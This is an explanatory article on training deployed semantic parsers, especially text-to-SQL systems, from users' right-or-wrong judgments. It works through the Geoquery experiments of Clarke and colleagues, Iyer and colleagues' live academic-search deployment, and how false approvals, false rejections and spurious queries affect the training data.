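# Improving Deployed Semantic Parsers from the Right-or-Wrong Judgments of Non-Expert Users

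## What a semantic parser is, and what its users can tell it

A semantic parser is a program that translates a question or command in ordinary language into a query that a computer can run. Such programs date back to the 1960s, and an early example, LUNAR, answered questions about a database of moon rocks in the early 1970s. Programmers wrote the rules of those early systems by hand. Later, researchers trained parsers on examples instead. In *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, Liang (2016) gives the example of the question "What is the largest prime less than 10?", which becomes the expression $\max(\text{primes} \cap (-\infty, 10))$ and yields 7 when run. Other parsers produce calendar commands, map searches, or queries in SQL, the standard database language. Parsing into SQL is called text-to-SQL.

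Once a parser is in use, its users can also say whether it got their questions right. Genie, a Databricks assistant that answers business questions from a firm's own data, shows users the prompt "Is this correct?" with every response, according to Microsoft's *Test and monitor a Genie Space*. How useful a click is depends on what the user knows and how much information the click leaves out.

### One question and its query

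Suppose a university department keeps a table called `students`, in which `gpa` is the grade point average, a mark out of 4:

| name | subject | year | gpa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | Physics | 1 | 3.9 |
| Ben | History | 2 | 3.2 |
| Chloe | Physics | 3 | 3.7 |
| Dev | History | 3 | 3.5 |
| Elena | Physics | 2 | 3.1 |
| Farid | History | 1 | 3.6 |

A tutor types "How many students have a GPA higher than 3.5?" A parser that understands the question writes:

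```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM students WHERE gpa > 3.5;
```

This query counts the rows whose `gpa` exceeds 3.5. The database finds Amira, Chloe and Farid and returns 3, which is the answer (also called the "denotation" in the literature). The gold query for a question is the correct query, written or checked by an expert.

The parser only produces the query, which the database then runs to do the counting. Liang points out that one can therefore understand the question about primes without working out that the answer is 7. The tutor likewise knows what she meant by her question but doesn't know the number that answers it.

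### Training on gold queries, and what they cost

In ordinary supervised training, the parser learns from pairs of a question and its gold query. A neural parser writes a query one token at a time, a token being a word or symbol such as `COUNT` or `>`, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, write the quantity that training makes as small as possible as

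$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{j}\log \pi_w(\bar y_{t,j}\mid \bar y_{t,<j},\,x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th of $n$ questions, $\bar y_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th token of its gold query, and $\pi_w$ is the probability that a parser with weights $w$ gives to that token after the tokens before it. Suppose that after `WHERE gpa` the parser gives `>=` a probability of 0.6 and `>` a probability of 0.3. The gold query has `>` there, so this position adds $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$ to the sum. If training raises the probability of `>` to 0.9, the contribution falls to about 0.11, and the probability of `>=` falls to at most 0.1 because the probabilities add up to one. A single pair of question and gold query corrects the parser in this way at every position of the query.

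The pairs are hard to get. For *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a widely used text-to-SQL collection, 11 computer science students spent about 1,000 hours producing 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries, or roughly six minutes a question, including the time it took to assemble 200 databases. The students had to understand each database's layout before they could write sensible questions about it. A different student then checked each query, native English speakers checked the wording of the questions, and the most experienced annotator went over everything again.

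Real queries are also much longer than the tutor's. Iyer, Konstas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Neural Semantic Parser from User Feedback*, print the SQL for "Most recent papers of Michael I. Jordan". It links three tables to find the author's papers, then links the same three again inside a nested query to find the latest year. Experts can miss an error in such a query even when they are looking for one. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, give the example of a request for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. One candidate query collects the first names of cat owners and the first names of dog owners and keeps the names on both lists. It looks correct, but if Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, it returns "Alice" even though neither student has both pets.

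The experts' pairs are themselves unreliable. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, a standard test set, and in 62.8% of the 121 examples they could check from a harder one, Spider 2.0-Snow. The count includes questions with more than one reasonable meaning, but many of the errors are wrong queries with mundane causes. For example, one annotator answered a question about grades 1 through 12 from a column headed "K-12", which includes kindergarten.

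The owner of a deployed parser has to keep reading new questions and paying someone to write queries for them. Yao, Tang and colleagues (2020) note in *An Imitation Game for Learning Semantic Parsers from User Interaction* that this also exposes users' private data to the annotators. Large language models have reduced the need for these question-query pairs but not removed it. They can write competent SQL for an unfamiliar database, but general training cannot teach them what a particular firm means by a "churned" customer, an example Databricks uses in its instructions to users.

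### From a corrected query down to a single click

Suppose the deployed parser got the tutor's question slightly wrong and produced `gpa >= 3.5`. The database counts Dev, whose average is exactly 3.5, and returns 4. The tutor could respond in several ways, some of which would give the parser much more information than others.

The most a user could supply is the correct query, which completely specifies what her question means. To write it, she has to know SQL and do an annotator's work unpaid. Some people around a deployed system can write SQL. According to Microsoft's page, Genie's editors correct the generated SQL and save it as an example for later questions. A non-expert user, meaning a person who cannot read or write the query language and often does not know the right answer, cannot do this.

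She might instead supply the correct answer, 3. A program can then run any number of candidate queries and keep those that return 3. Liang gives the training objective for this case as the logarithm of the total probability of all consistent queries:

$$\log \sum_{z\,:\,\text{answer}(z)=3} p_\theta(z\mid x)$$

Suppose the parser gives probability 0.5 to the query with `>=`, 0.3 to the gold query, 0.1 to a query that counts the physics students, and 0.1 to others that return neither 3 nor 4. There happen to be three physics students, so the gold query and the physics query both return the known answer, 3. Training pushes the parser towards dividing all the probability between these two queries in their original ratio, which gives 0.75 to the gold query and 0.25 to the physics query. The known answer therefore rules out the `>=` query, but not the physics query, which is also wrong.

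Token-level feedback, or marks on parts of the query, is roughly the next step down from the correct answer, though not strictly less informative. The tutor marks the table, the column and the number 3.5 as right and the comparison sign as wrong. She does not have to read SQL if the system translates the pieces for her, as Lawrence and Riezler do by turning a query into short statements with a yes or no beside each. Her marks cover only the query on the screen, whereas a known answer can be used to test thousands of others. But marking "subject is Physics" as wrong immediately exposes the error in the physics query, which checking against the correct answer would never reveal.

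A right-or-wrong judgment of a single output is the least informative kind of feedback. If a user marks the answer 4 wrong, the parser learns that 4 is incorrect, but not whether the fault lies in the sign, the column or the whole approach, or what to write instead. A "right" judgment is more informative. If the user is reliable and the question has only one correct answer, approving an answer is as good as supplying it. Iyer and colleagues describe the choice among such kinds of supervision as a trade-off between annotation effort and parser accuracy.

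### Binary feedback and bandit feedback

This last kind of response is often called both binary feedback and bandit feedback, but the two terms mean different things. Binary feedback is a judgment with two values, right or wrong, which Clarke, Goldwasser and colleagues (2010) write as +1 and −1 in *Driving Semantic Parsing from the World's Response*. Bandit feedback is a judgment of only the output that was shown. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler who pulls one arm sees what it pays, but not what the others would have paid.

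In symbols, let $\delta(x, y)$ be the verdict on output $y$ for question $x$. "Binary" restricts the values that $\delta$ can take. "Bandit" restricts the outputs $y$ at which anyone observes it. Either restriction can hold without the other:

| | The user judges only the output shown | Someone judges every candidate |
|---|---|---|
| **Right or wrong** | The tutor clicks "wrong" under the 4 | A program compares each candidate's answer with the known answer, 3 |
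| **Graded** | The tutor gives the 4 two stars out of five | An expert gives stars to ten candidate queries |

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, treat bandit feedback in general and let $\delta$ be any number, such as how many articles a reader opened from a recommended list. They note that stored feedback of this kind is hard to learn from because it is incomplete and biased. It has no verdicts on outputs the old system didn't give, and most of the outputs it does contain are ones that system favoured.

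Lawrence and Riezler's definition of human bandit feedback also requires that nobody know the gold query or the gold answer. If someone knew the gold answer, a program could grade any number of candidates against it, and the bandit restriction would disappear. The click under a Genie response is both binary and bandit feedback, as is most of the feedback a non-expert user can give.

### When the click is wrong, and when the click is right but the query is not

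A false approval occurs when the user marks a wrong query as right. For example, the tutor sees 4, finds nothing odd about it and clicks "right", although the query wrongly counted Dev.

A false rejection occurs when a user marks a correct query as wrong. This time the parser writes `gpa > 3.5` and the database returns 3. The tutor remembers four names on last term's honours list and does not know that Elena's average has since dropped to 3.1, so she clicks "wrong".

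A spurious query is one that returns the right answer but does not mean what the question means. The physics query is one:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM students WHERE subject = 'Physics';
```

It counts Amira, Chloe and Elena and returns 3. If a seventh student enrols in physics with an average of 2.9, it returns 4, while the gold query still returns 3. *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (Pasupat and Liang, 2016) shows how easily such queries arise. Its example is a table of a runner's results and the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" The correct answer is Thailand. A query for the venue with the largest recorded time also returns Thailand, and so does one that takes the year in the last row, subtracts one, and looks up the venue for that year.

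If the tutor sees only the number 3 and approves it, she is right about the answer. Her approval is still false by the definition above, because the query is wrong and gives the right answer only by coincidence. A parser that trains on her click may learn the wrong query. A better-informed tutor would not help. Researchers who check queries only by their answers will also record her click as a correct approval.

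Two rates describe how reliable users are. The false approval rate is the share of wrong queries that users mark as right, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct queries that they mark as wrong. The quality of the resulting training data also depends on how accurate the parser already is. For example, suppose the two rates are 50% and 10%, and the parser gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. Users approve 720 correct queries and 100 wrong ones, so 12% of approvals are mistaken. They reject 100 wrong queries and 80 correct ones, so 44% of rejections are mistaken. If the parser improves to 950 out of 1,000 and the two rates stay the same, only about 3% of approvals are mistaken, but 79% of rejections are (95 of 120).

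### Asking because one does not know

Clarke and colleagues wrote that binary feedback on answers "requires no expertise" and that any user can supply it. Yao and colleagues object that users would not have asked the question if they already knew the answer. They imagine putting the tutor's question to a massive table and getting the answer "103". A user could check the count by eye in a table of six students, but not in one with thousands of rows, where 103 would look no more or less likely than 97.

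The clicks still have some value. A tutor in a department of 600 will notice if the system reports 4,000 students, and a researcher may well recognise a colleague's latest papers. Lists of familiar things are easier to judge than counts, and large errors are easier to catch than small ones. Users miss the errors that look reasonable. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) likewise warns that a query that runs and returns a plausible number may have computed something other than what the user asked for, whereas a query that fails is safe because the user sees the failure.

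"Right" is not always well defined. Suppose one film rents at $6 for two days and another at $6 for six days, and someone asks for the average rental price per day. Averaging the two daily prices gives $2.00, but dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $1.50. A user who meant the second calculation should reject $2.00, while a user who asked the same question but meant the first should approve it. Neither can tell from the number alone which calculation the system made.

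Showing the query is a reasonable remedy for people who read SQL. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) calls the work of checking the "verification burden" and favours making the SQL visible, while noting that users struggle to find errors in SQL that a system has written. The tutor cannot read SQL, so seeing the query doesn't help her. She could easily say whether a student with exactly 3.5 should count, because she knows what she meant. To answer the prompt under the number 4, however, she would need to know what the database contains. Her click can therefore establish little about whether the answer is correct, and Databricks' *Use a Genie Agent to explore business data* tells users to choose "Yes" if the response "appears accurate".

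## Learning from right-or-wrong answers alone: Geoquery, 2010

Clarke and colleagues, then at the University of Illinois, trained a semantic parser without showing it any gold queries. After each output, they told it only whether the answer was right. They tested this on Geoquery, a small database of United States geography that comes with 880 English questions and a gold query for each. The database covers 386 cities and 46 rivers (MacCartney, 2015).

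Their running example is "What is the largest state that borders Texas?", for which the gold query is:

```
largest(state(next_to(const(texas))))
```

Read from the inside out, it starts with Texas, finds what borders Texas, keeps only the states, and takes the largest. Texas borders New Mexico, Oklahoma, Arkansas and Louisiana, and the largest of these is New Mexico.

### How the parser chooses a query

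Most parsers of the time extracted their grammar rules from gold queries, so without them they would have had no rules. Clarke and colleagues instead let their parser consider any well-formed query. It matches words to symbols, such as "borders" to `next_to`, and decides which symbol goes inside which. It starts with a small hand-made list of one or two words per symbol, and a dictionary of related words helps it match other words.

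Each of these choices has features, which are numbers describing it, such as how close a word's meaning is to a symbol's usual name. If $x$ is the question, $z$ a query, and $y$ the alignment (the record of which word produced which symbol), the parser returns the pair with the highest score:

$$(\hat y, \hat z) = \arg\max_{y,z}\; w^\top \Phi(x, y, z)$$

$\Phi$ lists the features of the whole output, and $w$ holds a weight for each feature. Learning changes $w$. Fixed rules exclude nonsensical outputs, such as a query for the length of anything but a river.

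The teacher is a function that runs the query and compares the result with a stored correct answer $r$:

$$\text{Feedback}(x, z) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if running } z \text{ returns } r\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

### The direct algorithm

Suppose the parser starts out by confusing two symbols and writes `smallest(state(next_to(const(texas))))`. The database returns Louisiana and the teacher returns −1.

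The direct algorithm treats learning as a matter of telling good outputs from bad ones. It repeats these steps:

1. The parser writes its best query for every training question, using the current weights.
2. The teacher marks each query +1 or −1.
3. The algorithm stores each output's features with its mark, after dividing the features by the length of the question so that long questions do not count for more.
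4. It trains a binary classifier (a linear support vector machine) on everything stored so far, and the classifier's weights become the parser's new $w$.

Training stops when a round adds no new examples. The classifier learns weights to give approved outputs high scores and rejected outputs low ones. The parser uses the same weights to pick the highest-scoring output, so training steers it towards outputs that resemble the approved ones.

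The −1 applies to the entire output, including the correct parts. In the Texas query, only `smallest` is wrong, but the matches for "borders" and "Texas" also go into the pool as features of a bad example. This is offset only if they also appear in approved outputs for other questions.

### The aggressive algorithm

The aggressive algorithm throws the rejected outputs away. It keeps at most one approved output per question, replacing it if a later round produces another. Then it trains a structural support vector machine, which learns to rank whole outputs. Say the parser eventually writes the gold query for the Texas question and gets +1. Training now looks for weights under which this output beats every alternative $(y', z')$ for the same question:

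$$w^\top \Phi(x, \hat y, \hat z) - w^\top \Phi(x, y', z') \;\ge\; \Delta - \xi$$

Here $\Delta$ counts the decisions on which the two outputs differ, and $\xi \ge 0$ is an allowance for failure that training keeps as small as possible. An alternative that differs in three decisions, for example, should score at least 3 lower than the approved output. A single approval therefore lowers the scores of thousands of queries that the parser never produced, whereas the direct algorithm can only lower the scores of queries that the teacher has rejected.

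This works only if the parser gets some questions right at the start. Clarke and colleagues chose the starting weights by hand, using the teacher's verdicts on the training questions as a guide. With these weights, the parser answered 22.2% of those questions correctly, which gives the aggressive algorithm about 55 approved outputs in the first round. After training on those, the parser gets a few more questions right. The algorithm adds the newly approved outputs to the pool and trains again, repeating this until the pool stops changing.

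### Results

Clarke and colleagues drew 250 questions at random for training and another 250 for testing. They counted a query as correct if it returned the right answer.

| | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights, no learning | 22.2% | not reported |
| Direct algorithm | 75.2% | 69.2% |
| Aggressive algorithm | 82.4% | 73.2% |
| Same parser trained on 250 gold queries | 87.6% | 80.4% |

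Training without gold queries lowered the aggressive algorithm's test score by 7.2 percentage points, or 18 of the 250 questions, to 73.2%. That was still a strong result for a method trained only on right-or-wrong answers. Parsers that other groups had trained on 600 to 800 gold queries scored between 79% and 87%, though on different test questions.

The aggressive algorithm beat the direct one by only ten test questions on one random split, so the ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. The aggressive algorithm was right and the direct one wrong on 16% of the training questions, and the reverse was true on 8.8%. The direct algorithm's accuracy fell after its first round, which Clarke and colleagues attributed to an excess of negative examples. The starting parser was right 22.2% of the time, so the first round yielded about 195 rejections and 55 approvals.

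Judging by a later experiment with the same parser, less of the improvement came from the teacher than the table suggests. In *Confidence Driven Unsupervised Semantic Parsing*, Goldwasser, Reichart and colleagues (2011) trained the parser on its own outputs, without any judgments. When they treated every output as correct and picked the training round whose outputs looked most consistent with one another, the parser scored 65.6%. Keeping only the outputs that fitted common patterns raised this to 66.4%. Their parser appears to have trained on the wording of the test questions, which may have helped. Even so, a perfect teacher added only about seven points to what the parser could get from the questions, the word list and the rules about well-formed queries.

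### Why a rejection says so little

To keep the search manageable, Clarke and colleagues limited the parser to an average of 13 candidate symbols per word. At that average, the four words "largest", "state", "borders" and "Texas" have $13^4 = 28{,}561$ combinations, before counting the different ways to nest them. The rules about well-formed queries remove many of these, but a great many remain. Rejecting the answer "Louisiana" rules out only the queries that return it.

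The parser can learn much more from an approval than from a rejection. Suppose it gives its best answer a 22% chance of being right. If a reliable teacher approves that answer, the chance rises to 100%. If the teacher rejects it, every other answer becomes $1/0.78$, or about 1.28, times as likely, but their order doesn't change. The parser's second choice may still be unlikely to be right. Even MacCartney's small hand-written grammar produces 28 candidate queries for a question about the high points of the states surrounding Mississippi, and only one of them returns the right answer.

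As the parser improves, this reverses. Once it gives its best answer a 90% chance of being right, an approval is expected, while a rejection multiplies the chance of each alternative by ten.

In *Learning From Natural Instructions*, Goldwasser and Roth call the difficulty of finding the error in a rejected query the "fault assignment problem". Their example is a question about the population of the largest city in New York, where the parser takes "New York" to mean the city instead of the state.

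They found a way to get more out of rejections by using approvals to locate the fault. If the parser has already produced an approved output $(y^*, z^*)$ for the same question, a rejection triggers this update:

$$w \leftarrow w + \Phi(x, y^*, z^*) - \Phi(x, \hat y, \hat z)$$

The correction changes only the weights of features that differ between the approved and rejected outputs. If the parser once wrote the correct Texas query and now writes the `smallest` version, the weights for `largest` and `smallest` change, but those for "borders" don't. If the algorithm has no approved output to compare with, it lowers the weights of all the features in the rejected one. This combined method scored 79.6% on the 250 test questions.

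When there is no approved output, a refinement penalizes the parts of the query unevenly. Each part receives a penalty proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the share of approved outputs in which those words led to that symbol. If "largest" nearly always becomes `largest` in approved outputs, it receives almost no penalty, while "New York", which is sometimes a city and sometimes a state, receives a larger one. This refinement brought accuracy to 81.6%, slightly above the 80.4% that Clarke and colleagues got from gold queries. The comparison is not clean, because the newer system also used a different training method and added words from approved outputs to its word list, but it suggests that the aggressive algorithm lost useful information by discarding every rejection.

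### Could any user have been the teacher?

Clarke and colleagues held that any user could supply this feedback, but their experiment had no users. They ran the gold queries on the database, stored the answers, and had a program compare each of the parser's answers with the stored one. The parser had no access to the gold queries, but the feedback it received depended on them.

A person could in principle write down the answers instead. Goldwasser and Roth point out that pairing "what is the capital of Texas?" with "Austin" is much easier than writing a query. That is true of that question, but others are harder to answer. One Geoquery question asks for the longest river through the states that border the state with the most neighbours. MacCartney remarks that nobody would ever ask this, but anyone who did would need an atlas and some time to judge the reply. The owner of a deployed system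 has no stored answers to its users' new questions.

The program also never misjudged an answer, but users will. If they misjudged 10% of the correct outputs and 10% of the wrong ones in the first round (about 55 and 195), they would approve about 50 correct queries and 20 wrong ones. More than a quarter of the aggressive algorithm's training examples would then be bad. The algorithm would train the parser to prefer each bad example to every alternative, including the correct query. If the parser repeated the mistake in the next round and the same user approved it again, the bad example would stay in the training pool. Clarke and colleagues did not test either algorithm with a teacher that made mistakes.

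The program would also accept spurious queries. For example, MacCartney's parser produces two queries for the highest mountain in Alaska, and both return Mount McKinley. One finds the highest of Alaska's mountains. The other finds the highest mountain in the database and checks that it is in Alaska, a method that would return nothing for Colorado. The test also compared only answers, so the reported accuracies count as correct any queries that gave the right answer by luck.

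Artzi and Zettlemoyer (2013), in *Weakly Supervised Learning of Semantic Parsers for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, measured something close to this gap. Their parser turns instructions such as "move forward twice to the chair" into movements on a simulated map, and the teacher checks only whether the movements end in the right place. The learner applies that check to many candidate queries for each instruction, so the feedback is binary but not bandit feedback. The trained parser reached the right place on 77.6% of single test instructions, but on the part of the test set that they annotated by hand, only 44% of its queries exactly matched the gold query. They attribute the difference partly to redundancy in the instructions, so not every mismatch is a serious misunderstanding, but checking only the outcome can clearly accept many wrong queries.

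The Geoquery teacher was a program with stored answers, so it could also judge a question again whenever the parser's output changed. Learning took about seven rounds, or up to 1,750 judgments on 250 questions, though many would have been for outputs the teacher had already judged. Goldwasser and Roth acknowledge that a learner may call the feedback function many times, but reply that this takes no extra effort once the function is built. That is true of a program, but a user sees one answer, may judge it, and leaves. If the retrained parser answers the same question differently a week later, the user is no longer there to judge the new answer.

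Without those repeat judgments, the aggressive algorithm would have kept its roughly 55 approvals from the first round and learned nothing from the other 195 questions. A deployed system has a steady supply of new questions, which could partly replace the later rounds, as Iyer and colleagues found when they deployed a parser to live users in 2017. The old questions would still have only one judgment each, and learning from those requires a different kind of algorithm.

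## User flags and a hired SQL writer: an academic search engine, 2017

Clarke and colleagues' aggressive algorithm discarded every output that its teacher rejected, because a rejection doesn't reveal what the parser should have written. Iyer and colleagues instead paid a programmer to write the correct query whenever a user rejected an answer. They put a text-to-SQL parser online for three days so that users could search a database of academic papers, and retrained it between groups of users. As far as they knew, they were the first to train a semantic parser through a live system.

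They used clicks to decide which questions needed a gold query, rather than learning from clicks alone, because earlier research had suggested that gold queries were the most effective training data. Choosing SQL made it easier to hire people to write gold queries. Many freelance programmers know SQL, whereas most parsers of the time produced specialised logical languages that few people outside the field could write.

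### The loop

The procedure runs as follows:

1. A program generates simple questions and their queries from templates.
2. The parser trains on these pairs and goes online.
3. A user types a question. The parser writes a query, the database runs it, and the user sees the result.
4. If the user approves the result, the system adds the question and the parser's own query to the training set.
5. If the user flags the result, the hired programmer writes a query for the question, and the system adds that pair instead.
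6. The parser retrains on the larger set and goes back online for new users.

Suppose a user asks for "papers at ACL 2016", ACL being a conference on computational linguistics. In simplified form, the correct query is:

```sql
SELECT paper.paperId
FROM paper, venue
WHERE paper.venueId = venue.venueId
  AND venue.venueName = 'ACL'
  AND paper.year = 2016;
```

If the parser leaves out the last line, the database lists ACL papers from every year. A user who notices will flag the result, and the programmer will write a query that includes the year. If the user approves the list, the system stores the question with the faulty query, and the next round of training treats that query as correct.

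### Training before there are any users

Iyer and colleagues wrote 22 templates to make the parser good enough that people would bother using it. The templates have blanks for table and column names, so they work for any database. They produce clumsy English, but the SQL always runs. One produces the question "Get all author having dataset as DATASET_TYPE". To write the matching SQL, the program looks for the shortest chain of links between the two tables, which here runs from authors to the papers they wrote to the datasets those papers used.

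This gave 640 examples. A second program expanded them to 1,746 by replacing random words with paraphrases from a public collection of more than 220 million pairs. Even with more artificial questions, the parser would still have needed real ones. Iyer and colleagues cite an earlier calendar experiment in which 48% of users' questions were of kinds the question generator could not produce.

The system also replaces names with their types, so the parser receives "papers at VENUE YEAR" and can apply what it learns about ACL to any other conference. It finds the names by looking up stretches of the question in a search engine built from the database, trying the longest first. The matching is loose enough that "Donald Knuth" matches "Donald E. Knuth". Once the parser has written its query, the system puts the names back.

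The parser itself is a neural network. Before choosing the $i$-th token of a query, it gives every word $j$ of the question a weight:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(h_i^\top F s_j)}{\sum_{k}\exp(h_i^\top F s_k)}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, s_j$$

Here $h_i$ is a list of numbers that describes the parser's state at that point, $s_j$ is a similar list for the $j$-th word, and $F$ is a matrix that the parser learns. The weighted average $c_i$ helps determine the probability of each possible next token. Suppose the parser has written the condition on the venue, and the products $h_i^\top F s_j$ are 0 for "papers", 1 for "VENUE" and 3 for "YEAR". If we ignore the word "at", the weights are about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, so "YEAR" has most of the influence on the next token.

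However, this procedure does not make the parser use every word. When Iyer and colleagues later examined queries that ran but gave wrong results, they found the parser had often ignored part of the question, such as "top" or "cited by both".

### What the users saw

These omissions are hard for users to spot. Iyer and colleagues give the ACL question as an example of a difficult case. A user who asks for ACL papers from 2016 and gets them from every year still sees a list of ACL papers, so the result looks plausible. A result can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the parser, such as the system mistaking one name for another or the database lacking some of the papers.

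The interface therefore offered five responses instead of two:

| Response | When to choose it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The user is satisfied with the result | The parser's query joined the training set |
| Incomplete Result | The query is right, but the database lacks some of the data | The parser's query joined the training set |
| Wrong Result | The result is identifiably wrong | The question went to the programmer |
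| Wrong Types | The system misidentified a name | The question went to the programmer |
| Can't Tell | The user is unsure | The question went to the programmer |

The learning algorithm reduced these responses to binary feedback, since each led to either an approval or an annotation. Treating "Can't Tell" as a flag was sensible, because the owner then has to get only one annotation, while making an unsure user guess might put a wrong query into the training set. "Incomplete Result" is harder to use properly, because the user has to decide that a query is right when its result looks wrong.

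Two aids were meant to help users decide whether an answer was right. The first was highlighting, which printed a type beside each name the system recognised, as in "Michael I. Jordan (AUTHOR)". This was useful because the program that extracted the database's lists of keywords and datasets from the papers had made a lot of errors. The second was a paraphrase. If the training set contained another question with the same query, apart from names, the interface displayed that question with the names from the user's question filled in.

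Only the paraphrase could have helped with the ACL question. Highlighting would have correctly marked ACL as a venue and 2016 as a year, but it would not have shown the user that the query ignored the year. A paraphrase might have read "papers published in ACL", and a careful user could have noticed that the year was missing.

But the paraphrase appeared only when the parser produced a query that was already in the training set. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, give some idea of how often wrong queries meet that condition. They tested a similar parser on the questions that Iyer and colleagues later released, and it got 89 of 218 wrong. In 40 cases, its query matched the one for another question in the collection, except for the names. In 44 cases, its query matched nothing in the collection, so a user would have had no paraphrase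 to check. The other five errors were wrong names.

### Three groups of ten students

The live study had three stages. For each, Iyer and colleagues recruited ten new users, all computer science graduate students, and had each one ask the system at least ten questions and judge the results. They hired the programmer through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, after a short SQL test. The programmer could check queries by running them on the database.

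| Stage | What the parser had trained on | Results that users approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Template questions only | 25% |
| 2 | Templates and the questions from stage 1 | 53.7% |
| 3 | Templates and the questions from stages 1 and 2 | 63.5% |

Approvals here include "Correct" and "Incomplete Result". The questions didn't get easier. The correct queries were of similar length and used a similar number of tables in all three stages. The improvement from stage 1 to stage 2 is too large to be chance. The later rise of about ten points is less certain, because with 100 to 150 questions per stage, a difference of that size could easily come from which ten students took part.

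Most of what the parser learned probably came from the programmer. Users flagged three quarters of the results in stage 1, so the parser entered stage 2 with about three programmer-written queries for every user-approved one. The parser could also already write the approved queries. Iyer and colleagues had no comparison group in which the programmer answered every question or the parser learned from approvals alone, so the study can't separate the two contributions. It does show how much work the users' clicks saved, since by stage 3 the programmer had to handle only a little over a third of the questions.

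These users were also better placed than most to judge the results. Graduate students in computer science know many of the researchers and conferences in their field, and could choose to ask about those. Many could presumably have read SQL, although Iyer and colleagues describe an interface that displays results, not queries. Iyer observes in his 2019 doctoral thesis, *Learning to Map Natural Language to General Purpose Source Code*, that non-expert users see only a program's output and cannot correct the code, so the code has to be exactly right.

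### How often the students were wrong

Iyer and colleagues checked the judgments from stage 3 for mistakes. Users had marked 6.1% of correct queries as wrong and 6.3% of wrong queries as right. Of all the queries, 22.3% had failed to run.

They do not give the counts behind these percentages, but it is possible to reconstruct them. The approval rate to two decimal places was 63.51%, and ten users with at least ten questions each must have asked at least 100. For any total between 100 and 210, only 94 approvals out of 148 questions gives 63.51%. The failed queries then number 33, which leaves 115 that ran. If the 6.3% refers only to wrong queries that ran, a single set of whole numbers fits all the published figures:

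| Reconstructed counts, stage 3 | Approved | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct query | 93 | 6 | 99 |
| Wrong query that ran | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Query that did not run | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| **Total** | **94** | **54** | **148** |

On this reconstruction, the parser was right 66.9% of the time (99 of 148), slightly more often than its users believed. Only one of the 94 approved pairs was wrong.

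The paper's wording, "6.3% of incorrect queries", could also include the queries that failed to run. In that case, the true accuracy $a$ has to satisfy

$$0.6351 = 0.939\,a + 0.063\,(1-a)$$

because the approvals consist of 93.9% of the correct queries and 6.3% of the wrong ones. This gives an accuracy of about 65.3%, with about 3.4% of approved pairs wrong. It also makes the users look less reliable. Nobody would approve a query that had failed to run, so all the false approvals must have come from the 12.4% of queries that ran and were wrong, and users must have approved roughly 18% of those. No whole numbers of questions fit this version, so the table is probably right.

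Either way, the false approval rate rests on very few cases. If it was one in 16, a single additional mistake would have doubled it, and if the 16 judgments were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 30%. The false rejection rate, six in 99, is somewhat less uncertain, with a range of roughly 2% to 13%. Iyer and colleagues also don't explain how they decided which queries were correct. If they compared only results, they would have counted spurious queries as correct.

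The reconstructed counts let us estimate how much the clicks helped. A program can detect without users' help that 33 of the queries failed. If the system had assumed that every query that ran was correct, 99 of 115 new training pairs (86%) would have been right. With the clicks, 93 of 94 (99%) were right. Users therefore removed 15 of the 16 wrong queries that the database couldn't catch, and mistakenly flagged six correct ones. A recent system, *TAHOE* (2026), divides the work in a similar way. It learns from failed queries automatically, asks users to accept or reject several candidates for each question, and logs the question for manual review if they reject them all.

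### What each mistake costs

A false rejection sends the programmer a question that the parser has already answered correctly. This happened with six of the 54 questions flagged in stage 3, so about 11% of the annotation work was unnecessary. Most of these mistakes involved questions that combine many rows, such as counts or totals, where the database was missing data. If a user knows that an author has written 60 papers and the system reports 45, "Wrong Result" is a natural response. The correct choice was "Incomplete Result", but a user can't tell from a total whether the query or the database is at fault.

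This costs only money as long as the programmer gets the query right. If the programmer makes a mistake, the loop replaces a correct query with a wrong one. Iyer and colleagues do not mention anyone else reviewing the programmer's work. The programmer also received only the question and had to guess what the user meant. Jin and colleagues found errors even in carefully prepared benchmark data. Some gold queries include boundary values that the question excludes, and others are meant to answer questions about schools but lack the filter that limits the results to schools.

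As parsers improve, a disagreement between the parser and the annotator is more likely to be the annotator's mistake. *GBV-SQL* (2025) examined the questions in Spider's development set on which its parser had been marked wrong. The benchmark was at fault in 183 cases and the parser in only 37. The parser's accuracy was 96.5% with the faulty examples excluded. A system this accurate would receive few justified flags, so its owner would want someone to compare the parser's query with the programmer's before replacing one with the other.

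A false approval is worse, because nobody looks at the question again. The faulty query joins the training set, and training raises the probability of every token in that query. The paraphrasing program also adds reworded versions of the question with the same faulty query, since it expands user questions as well as template questions. Iyer and colleagues added three paraphrases for each training example in their tests on standard datasets. At that rate, one mistaken click on the ACL question would produce four training examples whose queries leave out the year.

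The mistake could also mislead later users through the paraphrase aid. Suppose the training set pairs "papers at ACL 2016" with the query for all ACL papers. Another user asks for "ICRA papers from 2016", referring to a robotics conference, and the parser again leaves out the year. The system looks for a stored question with the same query and may find the one the first user wrongly approved. The interface would then display "papers at ICRA 2016", which would reassure the second user that the parser had understood. Iyer and colleagues do not discuss this, and they would have needed a longer deployment to observe it.

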